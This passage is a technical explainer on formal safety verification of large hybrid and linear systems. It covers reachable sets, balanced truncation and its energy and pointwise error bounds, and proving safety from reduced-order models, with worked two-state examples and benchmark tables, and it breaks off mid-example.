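# Model order reduction and assume-guarantee reasoning for verifying large hybrid systems

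## Hybrid systems, reachable sets and the cost of dimension

A hybrid system has a state that changes continuously under differential equations and also jumps between separate modes of operation. Examples include a car engine with a microprocessor regulating its fuel injection, a spacecraft that switches from approaching a target to docking with it, and a room with a thermostat. Where a failure could hurt someone, engineers want a mathematical proof that the system cannot enter a dangerous state, because tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try. Computer scientists and control theorists have worked on software for such proofs since the early 1990s. The main obstacle is that the computation needed grows steeply with the state dimension, which is the number of continuous variables needed to describe the system at an instant.

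Engineers can reduce the computation needed for verification in two broad ways. Model order reduction replaces the system by a smaller model whose outputs provably stay close to those of the original. Assume-guarantee reasoning splits the system into components and verifies each one under assumptions about the rest.

### Hybrid automata

The standard formal description of a hybrid system is the hybrid automaton. *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems* (Alur, Courcoubetis et al., 1995) gave an early general version, and *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) gave a definition close to today's. A hybrid automaton has a finite number of modes and a finite list of real-valued variables. Each mode has a set of differential equations that govern the variables while the system is in that mode, and an invariant, a condition that must hold for the system to stay there. Each switch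 between modes has a guard, the condition under which the switch can happen, and a reset, the change of state when it does.

Henzinger's first example is a thermostat with one variable, the temperature x, and two modes. With the heater off, the temperature follows x' = −0.1x, where x' is the rate of change of x, so the room cools towards zero. With the heater on, x' = 5 − 0.1x, and the room warms towards 50 degrees, where the two terms cancel. The system starts at 20 degrees with the heater off. The guard for switching on is x < 19 and the invariant of the "off" mode is x ≥ 18, so the heater may come on once the temperature drops below 19 and must come on by the time it reaches 18. Similarly, the heater may switch off once the temperature rises above 21 and must switch off by the time it reaches 22.

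Solving the equation for the first cooling phase shows that the temperature reaches 19 degrees after about 0.51 time units and 18 degrees after about 1.05. The first switch can happen at any time between these two, and each later switch also has a range of possible times. Even this small automaton therefore has infinitely many possible histories, and a claim such as "the temperature always stays between 18 and 22" is true only if it holds for all of them.

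The thermostat has no reset, since the temperature does not jump when the heater comes on. Henzinger gives an example with a reset, in which a train runs on a circular track with a gate. The variable x is the remaining distance to the gate, and the length of the track is uncertain, between 2,000 and 5,000 meters. When the train is 100 meters past the gate, x equals −100, and the reset replaces that value with some number between 1,900 and 4,900, the distance to the gate on the next lap.

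### Reachable sets and safety

Much of the theory of model reduction concerns equations that are linear and do not change with time. A linear time-invariant system has the form

x' = Ax + Bu,  y = Cx.

Here x is the list of n state variables and u is the list of inputs, such as control signals or disturbances. Engineers state the safety property in terms of the outputs y, which are usually few. A, B and C are constant matrices. A describes how the state variables affect one another, B describes how the inputs affect them, and C describes how to compute the outputs from the state. In a model of heat spreading through a solid block, x may hold thousands of temperatures, one for each grid point, while y is the single temperature at the center.

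Such a system has an explicit solution,

x(t) = e^(At) x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(A(t−s)) B u(s) ds,

in which e^(At) is the matrix exponential, the counterpart for matrices of the ordinary exponential function. The first term is the response to the starting state and the integral is the response to the inputs. The two simply add, so an analyst can bound them separately.

The reachable set is the set of states the system can reach from its allowed starting states under its allowed inputs, usually up to some time limit. Applying C to every state in this set gives the reachable outputs. A safety property specifies a forbidden region of outputs. *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) defines the system as safe when no reachable output lies in that region.

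Simulation cannot prove that a hybrid system is safe, because any number of runs leaves infinitely many untried. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a small automaton with four modes and three variables 5,000 times from random starting states, and only six runs entered one particular mode. They report that in more realistic systems, nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

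Computing the reachable set exactly is also usually impossible. Alur and colleagues treat a class of hybrid systems in which every variable changes at a constant rate within each mode, and even for this class the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance in finite time. Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true reachable set and may be larger. If the over-approximation does not overlap the forbidden region, neither does the true reachable set. These methods are therefore sound, meaning that they never declare an unsafe system safe.

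If the computed set touches the forbidden region, the check is inconclusive, because the system may be unsafe or the overlap may contain only states that the system cannot reach. Chen and Sankaranarayanan give an example with software that controls an insulin pump. For one controller setting, the analysis proved that a model patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. For another setting, it could not prove the bound, which does not mean that the glucose would ever exceed it.

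Soundness is also relative to the model. Alur and colleagues describe a water tank whose level falls by 2 inches a second with the pump off and rises by 1 inch a second with the pump on. A monitor signals the pump to turn on when the level falls to 5 inches and off when it rises to 10 inches, and the pump responds two seconds later. The level can therefore fall to 5 − 4 = 1 inch and rise to 10 + 2 = 12 inches, which are the limits they set out to prove. If a real pump took three seconds to respond, the tank would run dry, even though the proof would still be valid for the model.

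A proof about a model applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) describes a partial check, which is to record the real system and confirm that the model's reachable sets contain every recording. The check does not cover unrecorded behavior.

### Why the cost grows with dimension

The most common algorithms work by set propagation. The tool chooses a short time step δ and computes a set Ω₀ that contains every state reachable during the first step. It then moves that set forward again and again by the rule

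Ωₖ₊₁ = e^(Aδ) Ωₖ ⊕ V,

where V covers everything the inputs can add during one step. The sign ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of the other. When one of the sets meets a guard, the tool cuts out the part that satisfies the guard, applies the reset and starts again in the next mode.

The computation required then depends largely on how the computer stores a set. The obvious choice is a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and the simplest polytope is a box. Tran and colleagues point out that a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, which is 4 for a rectangle, 8 for a brick, over a million for 20 variables and about 10¹⁵ for 50. A program that stores corners has to move each of them at every step, and a direct Minkowski sum of two boxes takes 4ⁿ additions because it pairs every corner of one with every corner of the other. A box has only 2n faces,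 but the survey by Althoff and colleagues gives exponential complexity for the Minkowski sum of polytopes stored by their faces as well.

In *Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Control Systems Using Reduced-Order Models* (2004), Han and Krogh wrote that the tools of the time could handle fewer than six to eight state variables. They calculated that the number of operations in one time step of their algorithm grows roughly as n²2²ⁿ for n state variables, so each extra variable more than quadruples the work.

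That limit no longer applies, at least to linear systems without switching, largely because ways of storing sets have improved. A zonotope is stored as a center point and a list of vectors, called generators. Its points are the center plus the generators, each scaled by any factor between −1 and 1. A 20-dimensional box takes 420 numbers in this form, and the Minkowski sum of two zonotopes requires only adding their centers and combining their lists of generators. A support function gives how far a set extends in a given direction, so a tool can compute only the few directions that matter for the safety property.

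*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round of a friendly competition among verification tools for linear dynamics. The tool CORA verified a model of heat flow with 125,000 variables in about 20 minutes. Neither of the two competing tools has a result for the version with a million variables, whose matrix A would fill eight terabytes if stored in full. Chen and Sankaranarayanan cite work that handled larger linear systems, with more than a billion variables, by exploiting sparse equations and the fact that the starting and unsafe sets involved few of the variables.

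These records come from systems that never change mode. The heat model has no switching and no inputs, while the hybrid powertrain benchmark in the same competition has at most 51 continuous variables. Chen and Sankaranarayanan estimate that set propagation can generally handle hundreds of variables for linear hybrid systems and tens for nonlinear ones. The companion *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) on nonlinear dynamics covers six tools and seven benchmarks, only two of which had some hybrid aspects.

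New algorithms show the same gap. Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*, verified a linear model with 578 variables in under three seconds by taking large time steps when the forbidden region was far away. They leave hybrid systems to future work and expect that the preparatory computations after each switch could become a bottleneck.

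Guards cause much of the difficulty. A zonotope cut by a guard is generally no longer a zonotope, so the tool has to enclose the piece in a larger zonotope or use a shape that requires more computation. Guards also increase the number of sets. One mode produces a long sequence of sets, several of which may meet the guard, and each of those starts its own sequence in the next mode. In their survey, Althoff and colleagues describe the result as an exponentially increasing number of sets. Tools can merge the sets at each switch, but the merged set covers more than the original sets, and the excess may meet guards that the real system never reaches.

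Combining components makes verification harder still, because the numbers of variables add and the numbers of modes multiply. Henzinger's railroad crossing consists of a train with three modes and one variable, a controller with three modes and two variables, and a gate with four modes and one variable. Together they have four variables and up to 36 combinations of modes. Ten independent copies of the crossing, each no harder to understand than the original, would have 40 variables and up to 36¹⁰ combinations, which is more than three quadrillion.

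### Two remedies

One remedy is to shrink the model and account for the error this introduces. An engineer who cares about the temperature at the center of a block has no direct interest in the other 124,999 variables. Reduction methods such as balanced truncation, which drops the parts of the state that matter least to the link between inputs and outputs, turn the full-order model into a reduced-order model with far fewer variables and nearly the same outputs. Han and Krogh warn that the original system may still violate a property that holds for the reduced one. The reduced model can support a sound proof about the original if there is a proven bound on the distance between their outputs for every allowed starting state and input. If the bound is 0.5 degrees and the forbidden region begins at 25, it is enough to show that the reduced model stays below 24.5. Because of this stricter limit,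 the check may well fail for a safe system that climbs to 24.8. In experiments, Tran and colleagues reduced models with around a thousand variables to tens of variables, with errors still small enough to prove or disprove the properties of interest.

The other remedy is to split the system into groups of variables, which requires assumptions about how the groups interact. A single box over twenty variables has 1,048,576 corners, while four boxes over five variables each have 32 corners apiece, or 128 in total. Because the groups influence one another through the variables at their interfaces, the analyst treats whatever enters a group from outside as an input with a known range and verifies the group for every input in that range. A contract pairs an assumption about a group's surroundings with a guarantee that the group gives in return.

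Assume-guarantee reasoning loses some precision. If two rooms share a wall and the proof for one assumes only that the other stays between 18 and 22 degrees, it has to allow for a neighbor that jumps instantly between those extremes, which no real room does. Someone also has to prove the assumption. The natural way is to use the neighboring room's guarantee, but that guarantee may in turn depend on an assumption about the first room. Proving that each room stays in range as long as the other does is not enough alone, because it does not rule out both leaving the range at the same moment.

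## Balanced truncation and what its error bound says

Balanced truncation is the standard method for reducing a stable linear time-invariant system with a guaranteed error bound. Glover (1989), in *A Tutorial on Hankel-Norm Approximations*, traces the method to a 1981 paper by Moore and the error analysis to 1984 work by Enns and by Glover himself. Guiver and Opmeer (2014), in *Model Reduction by Balanced Truncation for Systems with Nuclear Hankel Operators*, note that Enns and Glover found the error bound independently and see this bound as the reason the method matters.

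The bound is easy to compute and in some cases exact. It limits the total energy of the error, but a safety proof needs a limit on the error at every instant. A pointwise bound also exists, but it is much looser, and two verification papers give it with different constants.

### What the Gramians measure

To decide which parts of the state to drop, balanced truncation compares how easily the inputs can drive the state in each direction with how strongly that direction affects the outputs. Two matrices, called Gramians, hold this information. For the system x' = Ax + Bu, y = Cx, the controllability Gramian P and the observability Gramian Q are the solutions of the two Lyapunov equations

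AP + PAᵀ + BBᵀ = 0,

AᵀQ + QA + CᵀC = 0,

where ᵀ marks the transpose of a matrix, with its rows and columns exchanged. The system has to be stable, meaning that its state dies away once the input stops. For an unstable system, Han and Krogh recommend separating the stable part from the unstable part and reducing only the stable one.

Both Gramians describe energies, where the energy of a signal is the integral of its square over time. The least input energy that can bring the system from rest to a state x is xᵀP⁻¹x. If the system starts at x and receives no further input, its output energy is xᵀQx. States along a direction in which P is small therefore take a lot of input energy to reach, and a state along a direction in which Q is small produces little output energy.

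Neither P nor Q is enough on its own to decide which states to drop, because a direction that is hard to reach may still dominate the output once the system gets there. The entries of both matrices also depend on the choice of units. Measuring a position in millimeters instead of meters multiplies its diagonal entry in P by a million and divides its diagonal entry in Q by a million. The eigenvalues of PQ do not change, and their square roots are the Hankel singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ.

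Hankel singular values are named after the Hankel operator, which *Hankel Operators and Model Reduction* (2001), a set of lecture notes, defines as a map from past inputs to future outputs. If the input stops at time zero, the state of the system at that moment determines the output afterwards. The square of a Hankel singular value is the ratio of output energy to input energy for one direction of the state. A direction with a small singular value transfers little energy from input to output, so dropping it should cause little error.

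### The algorithm

Tran and colleagues give the calculation in a form that a short program can follow:

1. Solve the two Lyapunov equations for P and Q.
2. Compute the Hankel singular values and put them, in decreasing order, on the diagonal of a matrix Σ.
3. Factor P as GGᵀ, then find a rotation K for which GᵀQG = KΣ²Kᵀ. Change to the new coordinates Hx, where H = Σ^(1/2)KᵀG⁻¹.
4. Keep the first k of the new coordinates and delete the rest.

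The third step changes to balanced coordinates, in which both Gramians equal Σ. The directions that are hardest to reach are then also the ones that affect the output least, and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ rank them. The fourth step forms the reduced model from the upper left k-by-k block of the balanced A, the first k rows of the balanced B and the first k columns of the balanced C. The input stays the same. Engineers usually truncate where the singular values fall sharply, and always between two values that differ.

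Solving the Lyapunov equations is the most computationally demanding step. A Gramian is generally a full table of n² numbers, even when most entries of A are zero. For the heat-flow model with 125,000 variables, one Gramian would take about 125 gigabytes in double precision.

### A system with two states

A small example shows both what the error bound gives and what it leaves out. Reiter, Embree and Gugercin (2020), in *On the Tigthness of the Balanced Truncation Error Bound*, use a formula that builds a balanced system from any chosen list of distinct singular values. In its simplest form, the formula sets the entries of A to

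Aᵢⱼ = −bᵢbⱼ / (σᵢ + σⱼ),

with B = b and C = bᵀ. Taking b = (1, 1) and the singular values 1 and 0.1 gives

x₁' = −0.5x₁ − 0.909x₂ + u,

x₂' = −0.909x₁ − 5x₂ + u,

y = x₁ + x₂.

This system is balanced. With Σ in place of P, each entry of the first Lyapunov equation is Aᵢⱼσⱼ + σᵢAⱼᵢ + bᵢbⱼ, which equals −1 + 1 = 0. The second equation is identical because A is symmetric and C is the transpose of B.

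Reaching the state (1, 0) from rest takes an input energy of at least 1, and the system then releases an output energy of 1. Reaching (0, 1) takes at least 10, and the system releases 0.1. For (0, 1), the ratio of output energy to minimum input energy is 0.01, and its square root is the singular value 0.1.

Deleting x₂ leaves the reduced model x' = −0.5x + u, y = x. If the input stays at 1 for a long time, the full model settles at an output of 2.2 and the reduced model at 2.0.

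### The energy bound

Let yᵣ be the output of the reduced model, and let ‖·‖ stand for the square root of a signal's energy. If both models start from the zero state and receive the same input, the result of Enns and Glover is

‖y − yᵣ‖ ≤ 2(σₖ₊₁ + … + σₙ) ‖u‖.

The energy gain of the error is at most twice the sum of the discarded singular values. This bound is a priori because it needs only the singular values of the original system, so an engineer can choose k before building any reduced model. *A time domain a posteriori error bound for balancing-related model order reduction* (2023) explains that the bound also holds over a limited period, because one can extend the input by zero after the period ends, and the error energy up to that moment cannot exceed the total.

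For the two-state system, the bound is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. A constant input of 1 produces a steady error of 2.2 − 2.0 = 0.2, so no smaller bound would hold. Glover shows that every model with k states has an error gain of at least σₖ₊₁, which is 0.1 here, so any other method of reducing the system to one state could at best halve the error gain.

The bound is exact when the reduction discards a single singular value, and Reiter and colleagues show when it is exact for several. Each state of a balanced system with one input and one output has a sign, plus or minus, that determines whether it adds to or subtracts from the steady output. If all the discarded states have the same sign, their errors add up under a constant input and the bound is exact. In their example, the singular values are 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, with signs plus, plus, minus and minus. Dropping the last two states gives an error gain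 of exactly 0.22. If the second state is dropped as well, the discarded signs are mixed and the true error is smaller than the bound of 2.22.

This kind of slack is typical of bounds that add up the errors of many small reductions. *Interface-Preserving H∞ Model Reduction of Network Systems* (2026) analyzes such a sum for a related method that removes states one at a time. The sum can overstate the total error because the individual errors may peak at different frequencies, or point in different output directions and partly cancel. The overstatement can grow with the number of steps.

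### Why this does not prove safety

A safety property fails if the output enters the forbidden region even for a moment, but an energy bound allows a large error if it is brief. Suppose the input in the two-state example never exceeds 1 in size and lasts for a time T. Its energy is then at most T, and the bound limits the root-mean-square error over that time to 0.2. An error that is 0.6 for a ninth of the time and zero otherwise has exactly this root-mean-square value.

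Errors of nearly this size do occur. The impulse response of a system is its output after a very short, sharp input, and Han and Krogh use it to bound the error at each instant. Let

g(t) = Ce^(At)B − Cᵣe^(Aᵣt)Bᵣ

be the difference between the impulse responses of the full and reduced models, where Aᵣ, Bᵣ and Cᵣ are the reduced matrices. If the models start at zero and the input is never larger than 1, the error at any instant is at most the integral of |g(t)| over all time. For one input and one output this is also the smallest valid limit, because some permitted input gets as close to it as one likes.

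In the two-state example, g starts at 1, drops below zero after about 0.30 time units and becomes positive again after about 2.66. The areas of the three parts are 0.11, 0.20 and 0.29. The steady error under a constant input is the sum of these areas with the second counted as negative, which is 0.20. The worst error at a single instant is three times as large, because all three areas count as positive and add up to 0.60.

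The input that produces this error stays at 1 for a long time, switches to −1 for about 2.36 time units and returns to 1 for the last 0.30. At the end, the full model's output is 0.21 and the reduced model's is −0.39. Suppose the safety requirement is a negative output at that moment. An engineer who used a margin of 0.2 would compute −0.39 + 0.2 = −0.19 and wrongly declare the system safe. With a margin of 0.60, the check would correctly be inconclusive.

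The mismatch involves the kind of input as well as the kind of error. *Minimizing transients via the Kreiss system norm* (Apkarian and Noll, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of disturbance: those with a limited total amount, those with limited energy, and persistent ones, which have a limited size at each moment but may never stop. Verification usually concerns persistent disturbances. For example, wind of at most 10 meters a second can blow indefinitely, and its energy then has no limit.

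*Model Reduction by Rational Interpolation* (2014) describes an error measure that falls between the two. The H₂ norm of the error is the square root of the integral of g(t)², and for a single output it bounds the error at every instant if the input has limited energy. In the two-state example the H₂ norm is about 0.31, so an input of size at most 1 that lasts for a time T causes an error of at most 0.31√T. This bound is tighter than the 0.60 that holds for all time only when T is less than about 3.7 time units.

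The energy bound also assumes a zero initial state. If the two-state system starts at (0, 1) with no input, the full model's output is immediately 1, but the reduced model keeps only the first coordinate, so its output stays at 0. The bound would allow no error here, because the input is zero. Verification that uses the bound therefore needs a separate limit on the error from nonzero initial states.

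### The pointwise bound and its constant

The integral of |g(t)| is an a posteriori bound, because computing it requires the reduced model. There is also an a priori version, which bounds the integral using only the discarded singular values. If the input never exceeds 1 in size and both models start at zero, it has the form

|y(t) − yᵣ(t)| ≤ c · [(2k + 1)σₖ₊₁ + (2k + 3)σₖ₊₂ + … + (2n − 1)σₙ],

so the weight on σⱼ is 2j − 1. Han and Krogh print the constant c as 4, and Tran and colleagues print it as 2. Both cite the same textbook for it, *Model Reduction for Control System Design* by Obinata and Anderson. Bounds of this type are older than the textbook. Lam and Anderson (1992), in *L1 impulse response error bound for balanced truncation*, had presented an a priori bound on the integral of the error impulse response, and Han and Krogh also refer to a 1987 chapter by Glover and Partington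 for a priori bounds.

For simplicity, we assume that the singular values are all different. The constant 4 then follows from published results if we remove the states one at a time, starting with the last.

The difference between the model with j states and the model with j − 1 is a linear system with j + (j − 1) = 2j − 1 states, so it has at most 2j − 1 nonzero Hankel singular values. By the energy bound, its energy gain is at most 2σⱼ. Glover notes that the gain of a system's Hankel operator cannot exceed the system's energy gain, so each of these singular values is also at most 2σⱼ, and their sum is at most 2(2j − 1)σⱼ.

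The last result needed is an inequality that Guiver and Opmeer quote from Glover, Curtain and Partington. The integral of the absolute impulse response of a stable system is at most twice the sum of its Hankel singular values. This bounds the error from one step by 4(2j − 1)σⱼ, and summing over the steps from n down to k + 1 gives the bound with c = 4. Han and Krogh add a condition on the singular values that is not needed for this argument.

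The constant 2 is wrong in general. The bound holds in the two-state example, where the formula with c = 2 gives 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 and the true worst error is 0.5985. But if the second singular value is 0.01 instead of 0.1, and everything else is built in the same way, the true error exceeds the value the formula gives.

| Discarded singular value | Energy bound | True worst error at an instant | Pointwise formula, c = 2 | Pointwise formula, c = 4 |
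|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5985 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0738 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

A tool that relied on the smaller constant could therefore classify an unsafe system as safe. The mistake does not affect Tran and colleagues' two main demonstrations, a model with 270 state variables and a pair of synchronized motors, because they obtained the error due to inputs by simulation instead of from the formula.

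They did so for the larger model because the a priori bound was too loose to be useful, even with the constant 2. The pointwise bound is loose because its weights are large. For a reduction from 270 states to 10 with c = 4, it multiplies the first discarded singular value by 84 and the last by 2,156, while the energy bound multiplies each by 2. The pointwise bound can still be small if the singular values fall very quickly, but a long tail of modest values makes it loose.

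Han and Krogh found a similar gap on a much smaller system, an electronic throttle with seven state variables. For a reduced model with four states, the a priori bound was 0.75, while the a posteriori bounds for the two outputs were 0.048 and 0.0053. With six states, the a priori bound was 0.0069 and both a posteriori bounds were below 0.0000005. The a posteriori bounds are smaller partly because they cover only a limited period. For a safety proof, it therefore makes sense to use the a priori bounds to choose the size of the reduced model and then compute that model's error.

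### Approximate Gramians and moment matching

All these bounds assume exact Gramians. For very large systems, programs usually compute approximations that take less memory, and *Quality of Approximate Balanced Truncation* (2024) points out that the classical bound does not strictly apply to the resulting models. Exact balanced truncation also guarantees that a stable system has a stable reduced model, but this guarantee can fail when the Gramians are approximate. In *Comparing (Empirical-Gramian-Based) Model Order Reduction Algorithms*, Himpe (2020) reduced a stable heat-flow model with 7,488 states to models of up to 50 states, using approximate Gramians estimated from simulated runs. Two variants of balanced truncation produced 25 and 21 unstable models.

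Moment matching is an alternative that requires less computation and no Gramians. The transfer function G(s) = C(sI − A)⁻¹B describes how strongly the system responds to inputs of each frequency. Moment matching chooses a reduced model whose transfer function has the same value and first few derivatives as G at selected points. This requires solving a modest number of systems of linear equations, each with n unknowns, which is fast when most entries of A are zero.

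For the two-state system, matching the value and the first derivative at s = 0 gives the model x' = −0.3645x + 0.802u, y = x. Its steady output under a constant input of 1 is 2.2, which is exactly right, whereas balanced truncation gave 2.0. The error appears at higher frequencies, and its largest energy gain is about 0.21, for inputs that oscillate roughly once every four time units. The two reduced models are about equally good by this measure, but balanced truncation gives the limit of 0.2 in advance. Moment matching has no comparable bound, so finding the 0.21 required comparing the reduced model with the original.

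## Proving safety of a large linear system from a reduced model

In 2004 Han and Krogh published a procedure for proving a large linear system safe from a reduced model, and Tran and colleagues extended it in 2016. It has five steps:

1. Stack the full and reduced models into one system whose output is the difference between their outputs.
2. Split this difference into a part due to the starting state and a part due to the input.
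3. Bound each part and add the two bounds.
4. Tighten the safety property by the total.
5. Compute the reachable set of the reduced model alone and check it against the tightened property.

Only the last step needs set propagation, and it involves k variables instead of n. The proof is sound if the bounds in the third step are valid, and most of the difficulty is in obtaining valid bounds.

### The stacked error system

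Let A, B and C be the matrices of the full model and Aᵣ, Bᵣ and Cᵣ those of the reduced one. The stacked system has the state z, which lists the n variables of the full model followed by the k variables of the reduced model:

z' = Āz + B̄u,  e = C̄z,

Ā = [A 0; 0 Aᵣ],  B̄ = [B; Bᵣ],  C̄ = [C −Cᵣ],

where a semicolon starts a new row of blocks. Both halves receive the same input. The reduced half starts at the reduced counterpart of the full model's starting state, which for balanced truncation means the first k balanced coordinates. The output e is then y − yᵣ, so any method that bounds the output of a linear system also bounds the reduction error.

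The explicit solution of a linear system splits e into two terms:

e(t) = C̄e^(Āt) z(0) + ∫₀ᵗ C̄e^(Ā(t−s)) B̄ u(s) ds.

The first term, e₁, is the error from the starting state, and the second, e₂, is the error from the input. In the two-state example of the previous section, e₂ stays below 0.60 for inputs of size at most 1. If the system starts at (0, 1), e₁ is 1 at first and smaller afterwards, so the outputs never differ by more than 1.60.

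Han and Krogh compute the bound as a function of time. The bound on e₂ can only grow, while e₁ may rise or fall and eventually decays in a stable system. A tool can therefore use a different margin at each time step.

### Tightening the safety property

Suppose the safe region is a polytope, which means that the outputs have to satisfy a list of inequalities

aᵢ₁y₁ + … + aᵢₚyₚ ≤ bᵢ,

and suppose the j-th output of the reduced model is always within δⱼ of the true one. The left side then changes by at most |aᵢ₁|δ₁ + … + |aᵢₚ|δₚ when the reduced outputs replace the true ones. The reduced model therefore has to satisfy

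aᵢ₁yᵣ₁ + … + aᵢₚyᵣₚ ≤ bᵢ − (|aᵢ₁|δ₁ + … + |aᵢₚ|δₚ).

If the property is instead given as a forbidden polytope, the same sum is added to the right-hand side, which enlarges the forbidden region. Tran and colleagues also give a version for ellipsoids, in which the radius of the safe region shrinks.

Their main example is a structural model of a module of the International Space Station, with 270 state variables, three inputs and three outputs. One of its safety conditions is 945y₁ + 326y₂ ≤ 0.95, and their error limits for the first two outputs are 0.00044 and 0.00028. These errors can change the left side by up to 945 × 0.00044 + 326 × 0.00028 ≈ 0.51, so the left side has to stay below 0.44 in the reduced model. The third output has to stay between −0.0005 and 0.0005. Its error limit is 0.0003, so it has to stay within ±0.0002 in the reduced model.

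A separate error limit for each output matters here. A cruder method uses a single limit on the length of the whole error vector, which is about 0.0006 for these three outputs. Since this is more than 0.0005, no safe values of the third output would remain.

The same reasoning can prove a system unsafe if the reduced model actually reaches an output that violates an inequality by more than the margin. Tran and colleagues note that the verification tool they used, SpaceEx, cannot establish this because it computes over-approximations. If the check is inconclusive, their algorithm adds one state to the reduced model and tries again.

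### Ways to bound the error

Either of the two pointwise bounds from the previous section can be used for the input error e₂. The a priori bound needs no simulation, while the a posteriori bound requires simulating the stacked system's impulse response once for each input.

To bound the error e₁ from the starting state, Han and Krogh simulate the stacked system from every corner of the set of starting states. Corners are enough because e₁ depends linearly on the starting state, so at each instant its size is largest at a corner. The number of corners doubles with every variable whose starting value is uncertain. A model of a hospital building has 11 such variables and therefore 2,048 corners, and simulating from all of them took 14 seconds in Tran and colleagues' tests. The space station model has 2²⁷⁰ corners, which is too many to simulate.

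When the starting set is a box, as in all of their benchmarks, this exponential cost is avoidable. At any instant, one component of e₁ is a weighted sum w₁x₁(0) + … + wₙxₙ(0). If xⱼ(0) lies within rⱼ of a central value cⱼ, the largest size of the sum is

|w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ| + |w₁|r₁ + … + |wₙ|rₙ.

One simulation for each starting variable gives all the weights. Bak and Duggirala (2017) use the same principle to compute reachable states in *Direct Verification of Linear Systems with over 10000 Dimensions*. Simulating the transposed system once for each output takes even less computation, so the space station would need three runs.

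Tran and colleagues give two bounds on e₁ that avoid simulation. The faster one works because, in balanced coordinates, the length of the state vector never grows while the input is zero. The error in output i is then at most the length of the i-th row of C̄ times the largest length of z(0). Their Theorem 1, however, uses the square of the row's length, because their proof bounds the square of the error and the theorem omits the final square root.

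The slip makes the formula too large for long rows and too small for short ones. If the two-state example runs a hundred times slower, with A divided by 100 and every entry of B and C equal to 0.1, the singular values stay the same. For the starting state (0, 1), the initial error is 0.1, but the printed formula gives 0.03, while the formula with the square root gives 0.17. The published results appear to use the correct version. For a benchmark with two motors, the printed formula would give at least 0.04 for the first output, judging by the motor matrices in the paper, but the reported value is 0.0098.

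The other bound is tighter but needs more computation, because computing it requires finding a matrix that satisfies certain inequalities. Antoine Girard and George Pappas introduced a related method in 2007 that bounds e₁ and e₂ together. Tran and colleagues compared all these methods on the same computer with a two-hour limit. In the table below, "theoretical" combines their faster bound on e₁ with the a priori bound on e₂, and "mixed" combines their tighter bound on e₁ with simulation for e₂. Pairs of numbers refer to two outputs.

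| Model and reduction | Simulation from corners | Girard and Pappas | Mixed | Theoretical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter, 28 to 10 states | 0.024, 0.038 | 160 | 0.030, 0.053 | 1.3, 1.9 |
| Building, 48 to 6 | 0.0058 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.28 |
| Partial differential equation, 84 to 6 | over 2 hours | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.89 |
| Space station, 270 to 10 | over 2 hours | over 2 hours | over 2 hours | 1.7 |
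| Test system FOM, 1,006 to 10 | over 2 hours | over 2 hours | over 2 hours | 3.5 |

The theoretical bound is the only one whose computation finished for the two largest models, in 12 and 48 seconds, but it is very loose. Using the constant 4 instead of 2 in the a priori formula would double the part of the bound due to the input.

Girard and Pappas's method had numerical problems. Its bound for the partial differential equation rose from 0.038 to 0.75 when the reduced model grew from 20 to 30 states, although a larger model should be more accurate. Tran and colleagues attribute similar results on the helicopter and the motors to ill-conditioned matrices, in which small rounding errors have large effects.

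### Simulation functions and approximate bisimulation

Girard and Pappas's approach rests on a more general idea than a simulated error. A simulation function V assigns a number V(x, xᵣ) ≥ 0 to every pair of a full state and a reduced state. For a chosen precision δ, it satisfies two conditions. The first is that V is at least as large as the distance between the outputs:

|y − yᵣ| ≤ V(x, xᵣ).

The second is that, whenever V(x, xᵣ) ≥ δ, every allowed input u of the full model has a matching allowed input uᵣ of the reduced model for which

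dV/dt ≤ 0.

If V starts at or below δ, it therefore never exceeds δ, and the outputs stay within δ of each other for all time.

The pairs of states with V ≤ δ form an approximate simulation relation. An approximate bisimulation relation is a set of pairs with outputs at most δ apart, such that every trajectory of either model has a matching trajectory of the other that keeps the pair in the set. The two models are approximately bisimilar with precision δ if every allowed starting state of each is also paired in this set with an allowed starting state of the other. Setting δ to zero gives exact bisimulation, in which the outputs are identical. Proving safety requires matching in only one direction, from the full model to the reduced one. The reverse direction is needed to conclude that the full model is unsafe because the reduced one is.

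For linear models, the usual choice is V = √(zᵀMz), where z is the stacked state and M is a symmetric matrix. Without inputs, the two conditions become matrix inequalities, which require that M − C̄ᵀC̄ have no negative eigenvalue and that ĀᵀM + MĀ have no positive one. Tran and colleagues' tighter bound on e₁ comes from essentially the same inequalities. With inputs, the second inequality has an extra term for the largest effect the inputs can have.

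In the two-state example, with a zero start and inputs of size at most 1, the best V of this form gives δ ≈ 0.76, compared with a true worst error of 0.60 and an a priori bound, with the constant 4, of 1.2. The method is reasonably tight on this small system, but M becomes very large for bigger ones. For the space station and its ten-state reduction, M has 39,340 independent entries. Tran and colleagues estimate that the computation grows as n⁶, so doubling the number of variables multiplies it by 64.

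Simulation functions have two advantages over the stacked simulation. They can handle unstable systems, and the reduced model's input may differ from the original's. A small example shows both:

x₁' = x₁ + u,  x₂' = −5x₂ + u,  y = x₁ + x₂,

with u between −1 and 1. The first variable is unstable, because without input it grows by a factor of e in each time unit. Take the reduced model xᵣ' = xᵣ + uᵣ, yᵣ = xᵣ. If both models receive the same input, a starting mismatch of 0.1 between x₁ and xᵣ grows to about 15 after five time units.

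Now let the reduced model's input be uᵣ = u + 2(x₁ − xᵣ). The mismatch then obeys (x₁ − xᵣ)' = −(x₁ − xᵣ) and dies away. The function

V = max(3|x₁ − xᵣ|, 1.5|x₂|)

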